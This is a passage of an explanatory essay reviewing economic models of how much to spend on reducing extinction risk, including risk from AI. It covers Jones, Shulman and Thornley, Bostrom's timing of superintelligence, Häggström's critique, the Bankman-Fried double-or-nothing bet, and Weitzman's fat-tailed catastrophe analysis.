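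The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, or nearly 1.6 years of GDP per person. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The problem seems to be in how the model handles time. According to Jones, it is worth spending something if this product is greater than 1:

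ξ × T × WTP.

In the baseline case, ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, is 0.5. T, the number of years of spending, is 10. WTP (willingness to pay), the value of removing all the removable risk, is 0.6 years' GDP. The product of the three is 3. But ten years of spending cost ten times as much as one year, so the product shouldn't include T. The model appears to count the benefits from all ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one.

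Without the factor of ten, the product is 0.3, and the best baseline budget is zero. A rough recalculation suggests zero would also be best in most of the simulations. The simpler product of 1.8% would be the total for the whole ten-year period, or about 0.18% of GDP a year.

Safety spending may still be worthwhile after this correction, because the baseline case assumes that money does very little to reduce the risk. In that case, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $9 trillion, nearly a third of annual US GDP, and would be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans. If the same cut cost $400 billion, it would be worth more than eight times its cost.

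Jones may therefore be right that governments should spend much more. In slides from August 2025, he said that spending $100 billion, or about a third of 1% of US GDP, was straightforward to justify. The spending would be worth that much to Americans alone if it cut the risk by only about 0.003 percentage points. He later told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

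### Shulman and Thornley's case for governments

Shulman and Thornley think that $400 billion is more than enough to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, which includes extinction but also disasters that leave billions alive.

The risk estimate relies mainly on Toby Ord's figures for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, and fewer than 9 billion are alive, so each person would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. The average American therefore has about a 1% risk of dying in a global catastrophe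 over the next decade, around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

The measures they recommend include prototype vaccines, better laboratory safety, a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, agreements to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety. The whole package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They work out its benefit to Americans from deliberately cautious assumptions:

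| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death (0.1 percentage points × 5/9) | About 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would be worth buying for their sake alone. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

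They conclude that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They also advise people who care greatly about future generations to ask governments for a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it would already fund most of the best ways to reduce existential risk. Voters would reject the heavy taxes that could be justified by counting the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

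Standard cost-benefit analysis wouldn't justify measures that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund these according to how much citizens are willing to give. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

### Does the spending work?

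The calculation depends on the cut of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley assume rather than measure. They ask readers to imagine all the ways the world could be, given the evidence, and argue that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it is if the risk over the decade is 1.85%, because the package would have to remove only about a twentieth of that risk. But if the risk were 0.1%, the package would have to remove all of it.

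Other evidence about costs doesn't narrow things down much. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* uses asteroid defence and climate policy as rough guides to the cost of cutting the probability of extinction by 0.01%. Its estimates range from $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year. The highest comes from cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which brings many other benefits and may do little to reduce extinction risk. AI Impacts calls the figures very rough and warns that the cost of reducing the risk from AI could be quite different.

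An agency that doesn't know how well a measure works can use the mean of the possible effects, as it can with an uncertain probability. The uncertainty isn't a reason to assume that the measure does nothing. The agency could also start with the most promising measures and stop paying for those that don't work.

The case for some of the package is firmer. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting their annual probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. The package's measures against pandemics should cost less than that, so they could be worth funding even without an estimate of extinction risk.

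Uncertainty about effectiveness matters much less for the running example, because cancelling the project would remove all the risk it creates.

### Can a value from risky jobs apply to extinction?

VSL studies usually measure what people pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies the result to a risk 100 times as large, where a curve describes what people would pay better than multiplying by 100 does. A bigger difference is that when a worker dies in an accident, almost everyone else survives. Chevalier points out that Jones has to assume extinction is exactly as bad as all the individual deaths added together, and that people may not value it that way.

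Chevalier looks at US spending on asteroid defence to see what a government will pay to prevent extinction. She estimates that spending about $3 billion over a decade halved an annual risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would devastate the country. If such an asteroid would kill all 340 million Americans, the programme saved about 4,100 lives in expectation, at around $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million.

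Chevalier's estimate is probably too low. About 40% of the annual risk comes from asteroids that could destroy a city but would leave most Americans alive. Counting only the larger asteroids gives about $1.2 million per life, which is still far below the VSL.

Low spending doesn't show that people think preventing extinction is worth so little. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it at all. She suggests the public may find it hard to judge whether spending is high enough when the risk is so small.

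The sum of individual payments could also be too low. The pay workers demand for a dangerous job mostly reflects their own risk of death and leaves out the other losses extinction would bring. On the logarithmic curve that illustrated Parfit's claim, the running example was about 13.6 times as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. At $10 million per life, preventing it would be worth about $1.1 trillion instead of $80 billion. Someone who accepts the egalitarian case for sharing the risk would put a lower price on preventing it.

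No country has a selfish reason to pay the full value of a cut in extinction risk, because other countries share the benefit. A worker who takes a safer job gets all the extra safety, but Americans make up only about 4% of the people at risk in the running example. Cancelling the project would be worth $80 billion to the world but only $3.4 billion to the United States, so if it cost $10 billion, a self-interested United States would not pay the whole bill.

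Chevalier expects some countries to rely on others to pay, as they have with asteroids. Worse, if the United States limited its own AI development, other countries might take bigger risks to gain an advantage. Shulman and Thornley see the gap between national and global benefits as a reason to cooperate, because countries that shared the cost could afford measures that none would fund alone.

### Other uses for the money

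A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still save fewer lives than other uses of the money. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their package costs about $2.2 million per expected American life saved. If a health programme could save lives for $1 million each, the same money would save more than twice as many people.

In the United States, analysts often judge medical treatments by whether they cost less than $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, which is a year of life in full health. By that standard, cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $206 billion, roughly half the cost of the package. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it since the mid-1990s. Adjusting it for inflation and economic growth would raise it to more than $100,000 and the benefit to about $412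 billion, barely more than the cost. If the package cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, as they expect, the benefit would easily exceed the cost at either threshold.

These figures are for the whole package, and some parts of it are probably much better value than others. An agency with a limited budget should compare what another million dollars would achieve in each part with what it would achieve in healthcare or road safety. The best parts might be better value than either, even if the package as a whole is not.

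Some ways of reducing risk also have drawbacks that safety budgets don't include. The economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Shulman and Thornley would disagree that slowing development is the only known way, since their package relies on safety research. But Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If they slow it down, their drawbacks include delaying any medical advances and higher incomes that AI would bring.

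## Weighing a chance of extinction against a large gain

Safety spending removes a risk that people would otherwise face. Decision-makers can also face the opposite choice, where a society can gain something good only by accepting some chance of extinction. The project in the running example presumably has benefits, but the expected-deaths figure leaves them out, so it can't show how large they would have to be to justify the risk.

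A utility function can. Take u(c) = 7 − 1/c again, with today's consumption at 1 and death at 0, so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Someone who accepts a probability p of dying in return for a lasting rise in consumption to c breaks even when

(1 − p)(7 − 1/c) = 6, which gives c = (1 − p)/(1 − 7p).

The logarithmic function 6 + ln c assigns the same value to a year of life today, and its break-even level is c = e^(6p/(1−p)).

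| Risk accepted | Consumption needed with 7 − 1/c | Consumption needed with 6 + ln c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0006% higher | 0.0006% higher |
| 1% | 6.5% higher | 6.2% higher |
| 10% | 3 times as high | 1.9 times as high |
| 1 in 7 | No amount is enough | 2.7 times as high |
| 1 in 3 | No amount is enough | 20 times as high |
| 1 in 2 | No amount is enough | 403 times as high |

The choice of utility curve hardly matters when the risk is one in a million. An average American would need about 25 cents a year, or $10 over 40 years, to accept that risk, the same amount they would pay to remove it. If only people now alive count, a project that made each of them a dollar a year better off would easily be worth a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all.

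For larger risks, the choice of utility curve matters a great deal. With 7 − 1/c, utility can't rise above 7 however rich people become. A 6-in-7 chance of a utility of 7 has an expected utility of 6, which people have already, so no gain in consumption can make up for a risk of 1 in 7 or more. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can make up for any risk short of certain death.

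People would also need much more to accept a large risk than they would give up to remove one. With the first curve, someone would give up 37.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk but would need 200% more consumption to take one on, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

Small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a society keeps approving projects that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and add just enough consumption to make up for that risk. With the first curve, each project has to add more consumption than the last, because the people it endangers have better lives to lose and benefit less from another dollar. After about 154,000 projects, no amount of extra consumption would make up for the risk of another.

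### How long to use a dangerous technology

Charles Jones, whose estimates for safety spending came later, first studied a technology that makes people richer for as long as they dare to use it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption at a rate g while people use it, and that each year of use brings a probability h of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, people choose the number of years, T, in advance. All the growth and all the risk then arrive at once, and the survivors' consumption stays constant for ever. Starting from today's level of 1, consumption reaches e^(gT) and the chance of survival is e^(−hT), so the best T maximizes

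e^(−hT) × u(e^(gT)).

One more year of use brings a probability h of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by gc, and each extra unit adds u′(c) of utility. People should stop when the loss has caught up with the gain:

h × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/h.

The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about six in the United States today and rises as people get richer. People should therefore use AI until the value of life equals growth divided by risk. Neither the size of the population nor the discount rate affects how long they should use it, because each multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor.

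Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the usual American growth rate. If the risk is 1% a year, g/h is 10, and people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption:

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use AI at all. The cut-off is a risk of 1.67% a year for all three curves.

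Jones says he made up the 1% and the 2% to illustrate the trade-off. With log utility, a small reduction in the annual risk can raise the total risk of extinction, because people should then use AI for much longer. At 1.6% a year, they should use it for two and a half years and accept a total risk of 4%. At 0.5% a year, they should use it for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%, by which time consumption would have risen more than a million-fold. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the annual risk.

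The rule also gives different answers for rich and poor people. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of the person's own consumption, where c is 1 for an average American. Someone with half the American average therefore values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption instead of six. They would accept the 2% annual risk that an average American should refuse, and use AI for about five years. But the formula can't be right for much poorer people, because it implies that life is no better than death at a seventh of average American consumption, or roughly $6,000 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and few of them would say their lives are no better than death.

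### A single gamble on faster growth

The rule for stopping assumes that consumption never grows without AI, which makes the gamble look better than it is. In Jones's second model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year. With AI, everyone faces a single risk of extinction at the start, and consumption grows by 10% a year if they survive. The highest risk worth taking is 35% if γ is just above 1, 4.9% if it is 2 and 1.9% if it is 3.

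Even infinite wealth can make little difference when utility has a ceiling. If AI brought infinite consumption immediately, the highest acceptable risk would rise to 93% with γ just above 1, but only to 7.1% with γ = 2. The second figure is half the 1 in 7 in the first table, because ordinary growth would have brought people part of the way to the ceiling anyway.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar comparison and reach much stricter limits. They imagine that AI takes over economic decision-making and either kills everyone at once or lets consumption grow far faster than the 1.75% a year they expect without it. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the highest risk worth taking is 45% for log utility, 0.28% for γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% for γ = 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the probability in their table is 0.0028.)

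Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value Growiec and Prettner place on a year of life. They set utility to zero at subsistence and measure consumption in multiples of it. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, so if today's consumption is $47,000 a year, subsistence is one dollar a year. People are then so close to maximum utility that extra consumption can hardly help them. A year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption with γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 with γ = 2, while studies of what people pay for safety suggest it is worth six years' consumption.

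The next table keeps their growth and discount rates but makes a year of life worth six years' consumption today.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The ceiling on utility still makes people much more cautious, but the limit for γ = 2 is now 1 in 13 instead of about 1 in 87,000. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They may be right, but their near-zero limits don't establish it.

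They also find that, with γ = 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates, the planner in their model would accept AI even if human extinction were certain, provided it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is the 0.28% limit in another form, because at 3% a year, everything that happens after year 196 makes up only 0.28% of the value of the future. Anyone who finds this result appalling has a reason to reject the discount rate.

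### When the gain is a longer life

In both models so far, people gain only more consumption. Jones found that a much larger risk becomes acceptable if AI also helps them live longer. He supposes that AI halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3.

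The ceiling applies to utility in each year, so living twice as long can still double a person's total utility. In the paper's terms, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Without any discounting, a doubled lifespan would justify a 50% risk of extinction. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year. Adding the death rate gives a total rate of 2% without AI and 1.5% with it, so a life with constant consumption would be worth a third more with AI. That alone justifies a 25% risk, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk.

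A lower discount rate, which means caring more about the future, makes people more cautious if AI brings infinite consumption but no extra years, because they have more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate makes them much more willing to accept the risk. With a low enough discount rate, Jones gets an acceptable extinction risk of 91% even for γ = 2.

Most of that 91% comes from extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so with fewer deaths the population grows faster forever. He also tries a version in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. The population then doubles only once, and the acceptable risk is 50%. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births. Humanity would then have no more years of life than before, so on the total view only an improvement in the quality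 of those years could justify the risk.

Jones also acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is much worse than its death toll alone suggests should accept less risk than these models allow.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument from longer life much further. He asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if only people alive today count. Opponents compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it instead to dangerous surgery for a patient who needs it, because everyone alive today will die anyway without some medical breakthrough.

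His first model takes people to have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence doesn't kill them, he assumes that it will give them medicine that keeps them as healthy as 20-year-olds. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people of that age die each year, and at that rate the average person would live for another 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

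(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 in 3.

The 97% limit depends on several things that the first model leaves out. One is the chance that superintelligence spares everyone but doesn't stop them ageing. If people lived the 1,400 years in only one in ten of the futures in which they survive, and their usual 40 in the rest, the limit would fall to 77%. With one in a hundred, it would fall to 25%.

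The limit also depends heavily on time preference. Bostrom doesn't discount future years in this first comparison. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today and the usual 40 are worth about 18, so the limit drops to 44%. Even immortality would raise it only to 45%.

People may also care less about their thousandth year than about their fiftieth. Bostrom notes that few would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He models this preference with a CRRA function over years of life instead of consumption, using γ = 0.26, which he takes as typical of health economics studies. With that value, doubling one's remaining life is worth a risk of immediate death of up to 40%, and the 97% limit falls only to 93%. But applying estimates from ordinary lifespans to one of 1,400 years is a huge extrapolation.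 A person whose utility levelled off after 200 years would accept much less risk.

### Launching later

The biggest omission is that the first model offers only two options, launching now and never launching. People could also wait while researchers made superintelligence safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that m₀ = 1/40 of people die each year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 die each year after a successful one. The risk of extinction starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The best time to launch is

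t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. If waiting is worthwhile at all, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Waiting longer than that would cost more through ordinary deaths than it saved through greater safety.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first model would recommend an immediate launch, since 50% is far below 97%. Once waiting is possible, the best launch date is years away, and it moves as Bostrom adds discounting, a better quality of life and diminishing returns to extra years:

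| Assumption about years of life | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3%, and life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with γ = 0.26 over years of life | 8.4 years | 21% |

These risks are much lower than 97% but still enormous. In the first row, people should go ahead despite a nearly 1-in-5 chance of killing everyone.

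The model overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the population a year. His assumption that 2.5% die each year gives the right life expectancy, but it spreads deaths evenly over time when most people will die decades from now. If we used the actual death rate and counted every year equally, it would be worth waiting until the risk fell to about 6% instead of 19%. This threshold would rise as the present population aged, but the best wait would still be considerably longer than 9.4 years.

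The longest delays are justified when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after a system becomes available, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore favours developing the technology quickly and pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. If tests could reveal how dangerous the system was, the release date should depend on the results. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

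People would want different launch dates. Old and sick people have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one, while a healthy 20-year-old can more safely wait. Giving priority to the worst off would generally favor an earlier launch. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by moving AI development to less careful countries or by becoming permanent.

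### The people and preferences left out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström expressed shock that Bostrom had counted only people now alive, since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to the number of people who might live in the future. That choice largely determines the answer. If superintelligence gave 8 billion people 1,360 extra years each, they would gain about 10¹³ years of life. Bostrom's 2013 calculation gave 10¹⁸ years of life for the future of humanity on Earth. Someone who counted all those years equally, and who thought the Earth would hold the same number of people either way, should accept a risk of no more than about 1 in 90,000 for the sake of the present generation. Bostrom similarly concluded in a 2003 paper that even very long delays to new technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

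Counting future people can also change whether the one-in-a-million project is worthwhile. If the gain lasts as long as humanity does, a 0.0006% rise in consumption is still enough, because the gain and the loss from extinction both grow with the length of the future. But if only the people alive this century benefit, the utility function 7 − 1/c implies that they would need about 0.6% more consumption to justify the risk if humanity could otherwise expect 1,000 centuries at its present size, and 6.4% more if it could expect 10,000. If humanity had all 10¹⁶ lives ahead of it, no gain to the present generation would be enough, because the expected loss would be 7.5 times the utility that unlimited consumption could add for that generation.

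Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and ignores most of what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after them, whether or not they would be there to enjoy it. Häggström thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, the answer wouldn't be 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom's own remark about the coin flip suggests that people are more cautious than a simple count of years implies. (Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.)

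Bostrom thinks that preferences based on concern for other people roughly cancel out. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for hers. Häggström replies that this covers only people who already exist. Someone might prefer a later launch for the sake of generations not yet born, but the unborn can't prefer an earlier one in return.

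Bostrom responds to the charge that he left out most of ethics by saying that he did so openly. He says in the paper that he considers only existing people and that the results don't by themselves support any policy. He has since told critics that he wouldn't defend this view as the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a more complicated one and that its implications are worth working out. Häggström considers this a way of avoiding responsibility, because readers will remember the advice to hurry and forget the conditions attached to it. Häggström is right that the comparison with surgery is easy to remember without those conditions. Surgery also differs from extinction because other people survive if the patient dies.

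In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk of extinction to be read as the expected share of the population that dies. The first model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would condemn the second, but by Parfit's reasoning the first is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom has replied, on grounds other than life expectancy, that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that some egalitarians would object to the unequal result.

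### Double or nothing

Growiec and Prettner worry that the decision to take the gamble will rest with a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who seem unusually willing to risk everything. The best-known statement of that attitude came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in January 2022 for a podcast episode, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

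Bankman-Fried had just said that he felt "very strongly" that someone who wants to maximize total welfare should be neutral about risk. He accepted the game on the condition that the two Earths could not affect each other. This condition matters because if people from the first Earth would eventually have settled the second one anyway, creating a copy of humanity there wouldn't double the value of the future.

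Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. The results after several rounds are:

| Rounds | Earths if humanity survives | Chance of survival | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 1.22 |

Ten rounds raise the expected value by 22% but almost certainly end in human extinction. A risk-neutral player would still want an eleventh, because each round raises the expected value by another 2%. No number of rounds is therefore best, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. When Cowen raised this, Bankman-Fried answered that the game might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

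Expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to play. If having no Earth has a utility of 0 and having one Earth has a utility of 1, the first round is worth playing only if having two Earths has a utility above 1/0.51, or about 1.96. The second Earth must therefore add at least 96% as much utility as the first. On the logarithmic curve that illustrated Parfit's view, a second 8 billion people add only about 5% as much utility as the first 8 billion, so someone whose utility follows that curve should refuse any extinction risk above 4.9% in exchange for doubling the population.

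The bet is harder to refuse for a person who holds the total view and agrees with Broome that utility should measure only goodness. If the second Earth is as good as the first, it adds as much utility, so the bet is favourable. Such a person can doubt that anyone could offer the bet, but if they accept its terms, they have to take it or give up one of the two views.

A ceiling on utility would eventually end the game, though perhaps too late. Suppose utility rises in proportion to the number of Earths up to 1,000 and then stops. The player should play nine rounds and stop at 512 Earths, because a 51% chance of reaching the ceiling would no longer be worth the risk of losing them all. But humanity's chance of surviving all nine rounds is only about 1 in 430.

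In March 2024, a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) relays a reporter's account of the hearing, in which the judge described Bankman-Fried as someone who would bet the survival of life on Earth on a coin toss.

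## Including the disasters short of extinction

Most of the calculations so far, like the double-or-nothing game, have had only two possible outcomes, one of which is extinction. But an accident that could kill everyone may be more likely to kill some people and leave the rest worse off. Suppose the project in the running example also has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 800 million people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 80 million. Each of these risks adds 8,000 expected deaths, the same number as the risk of extinction, so counting only extinction misses two-thirds of the expected deaths.

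The calculation also leaves out the survivors of a disaster short of extinction, who might live for generations with ruined farms and little trade. Protection does the most good in these cases. Stored food, for example, could feed survivors, but it is useless after extinction and hardly anyone needs it if nothing goes wrong.

### What a dollar is worth in a ruined world

With γ = 2, marginal utility is 1/c², where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. An extra dollar adds a quarter as much utility as it does today if consumption doubles, and 25 times as much if consumption falls to a fifth of today's level.

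Expected marginal utility is the average of marginal utility over all possible futures, weighted by probability. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) shows how to use it to price protection. Leaving aside pure time preference, it is the number of dollars people should be willing to give up today for one extra dollar certain to arrive in the future.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that consumption doubles and a 1% chance that it falls to a fifth. Expected marginal utility is

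(0.99 × 0.25) + (0.01 × 25) ≈ 0.50,

so people should pay about 50 cents for a guaranteed future dollar. Half of that comes from the 1% chance of ruin, and an analyst who ignored it would stop at 25 cents.

### How quickly worse disasters become rarer

The price of protection against disasters depends on how quickly worse disasters become rarer. In a fat-tailed distribution, they become rarer only slowly. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, compare a normal distribution, where 0.13% of outcomes are more than three standard deviations above the mean, with a typical fat-tailed one, where 1.5% are. They add that in a fat-tailed distribution, the worst disaster so far is a poor guide to how bad the next record-breaking one will be.

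For a simple example, suppose that consumption never rises above today's level and that the chance of its falling below 1/k of that level is k^(−a). A smaller a means a fatter tail. Expected marginal utility is then

∫₀¹ c^(−γ) × a c^(a−1) dc = a/(a − γ)

if a is greater than γ, and infinite otherwise. With γ = 2, the values are:

| a | Chance that consumption falls below a tenth | Expected marginal utility |
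|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 316 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | Infinite |

Falls below a tenth account for 1% of expected marginal utility when a is 4, and 32% when a is 2.5. When a is 2, each tenfold deeper fall is 100 times less likely, but a dollar is worth 100 times as much after it. Each tenfold deeper fall therefore adds the same amount to the total, which grows without limit.

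Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, calls this last case strong tail dominance and illustrates it with a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners might start with once-a-century earthquakes, then include rarer and rarer ones. Usually the safe distance from the fault soon stops changing. Under strong tail dominance, it keeps growing as they add rarer earthquakes, so no distance is enough.

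Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see how fat the tail of economic disasters is. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. For the whole set of disasters he estimated an exponent of 4.22, which suggests a fairly thin tail. For falls of more than 70% the estimate was only 2.36, give or take 0.75.

Nordhaus concluded that the tail was not fat enough for strong tail dominance. With an exponent of 3, he wrote, γ would have to be at least 4. He seems to have confused two exponents. The one he estimated from the data corresponds to a in the formula above, so a γ of 3 would be enough. For the deepest falls, the usual γ of 2 is within the margin of error. Those falls are weak evidence, though, because the very worst all come from Liberia, and a country in ruins can get food and money from abroad, which would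 not be possible after a global disaster.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that more data of this kind would never settle the matter. He compared consumption today with consumption about two centuries from now, and proved what he called the dismal theorem. In plain words, its assumptions are:

- People remain averse to risk however poor they become.
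- The growth of consumption is random, and nobody knows how widely its possible values are spread.
- Before seeing any data, people consider very large spreads unlikely, but not so unlikely that they can rule them out.
- They have a finite number of observations.
- Nothing sets a lower limit on consumption.

Expected marginal utility is then infinite, however many observations people have.

The data don't help because extreme events are rare, so a limited sample gives little information about how often they happen. Suppose growth follows a normal distribution. If people knew its spread, they could put the chance of a shortfall of six standard deviations at about 1 in a billion. If they had to estimate the spread from ten observations, they would have to allow for it being larger than it looked, and the chance would be about 1 in 15,000.

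The uncertainty in Weitzman's model is about growth, which is the logarithm of consumption, and this makes the tail fatter than any in the table. With ten observations, a fall to a ten-thousandth of today's consumption is roughly 1,000 times less likely than a fall to a hundredth, but with γ = 2 a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much after the larger fall. A fall to a hundred-millionth is about 1,000 times less likely again, but the value of a dollar rises by another factor of 100 million. With more observations, consumption only has to fall further before the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability drops.

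### A price for civilization

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor under consumption, below which people die. Its level depends on λ, which is like the value of a statistical life but for a whole society, measured in multiples of its current consumption. With γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption.

The function 7 − 1/c, used earlier for safety spending, is the same model with λ = 6. Replacing 6 with λ in the earlier formula gives the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a risk p, which is λp/(1 + λp).

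| λ | Floor on consumption | Worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk | Worth paying to remove a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One-seventh | 2.9% | 0.0006% |
| 100 | About 1% | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | About 0.1% | 83% | 0.1% |

Weitzman took 100 from studies of the value of a statistical life, and gave the 83% to illustrate what a higher value would mean. He thought civilization, or life on Earth, was presumably worth much more than 100.

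Even 100 looks too high for a payment that continues for the rest of people's lives, because it compares the value of a whole remaining life with one year's consumption, whereas a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. A higher λ could still make sense for someone who thinks extinction would destroy more than the lives of the people it killed. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, asks whether the value of civilization is just the sum of the values of individual lives, and anyone who accepts Parfit's claim about the last survivors would say it isn't.

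Weitzman argued that an analyst can always get rid of the infinity by imposing a floor, but if the tail is fat, the answer then depends on where the floor is, and we can't learn from experience where to put it. He therefore thought that anyone who left the tail out of a cost-benefit analysis of climate change should have to explain why it didn't matter. He didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing a catastrophe, and he admitted that he didn't know how much more cautious it should be.

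Weitzman was blunter in a later paper, *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), where he called the infinite result "absurd" and said something must be very wrong with the model behind it. He kept the theorem as a warning against looking only at likely outcomes.

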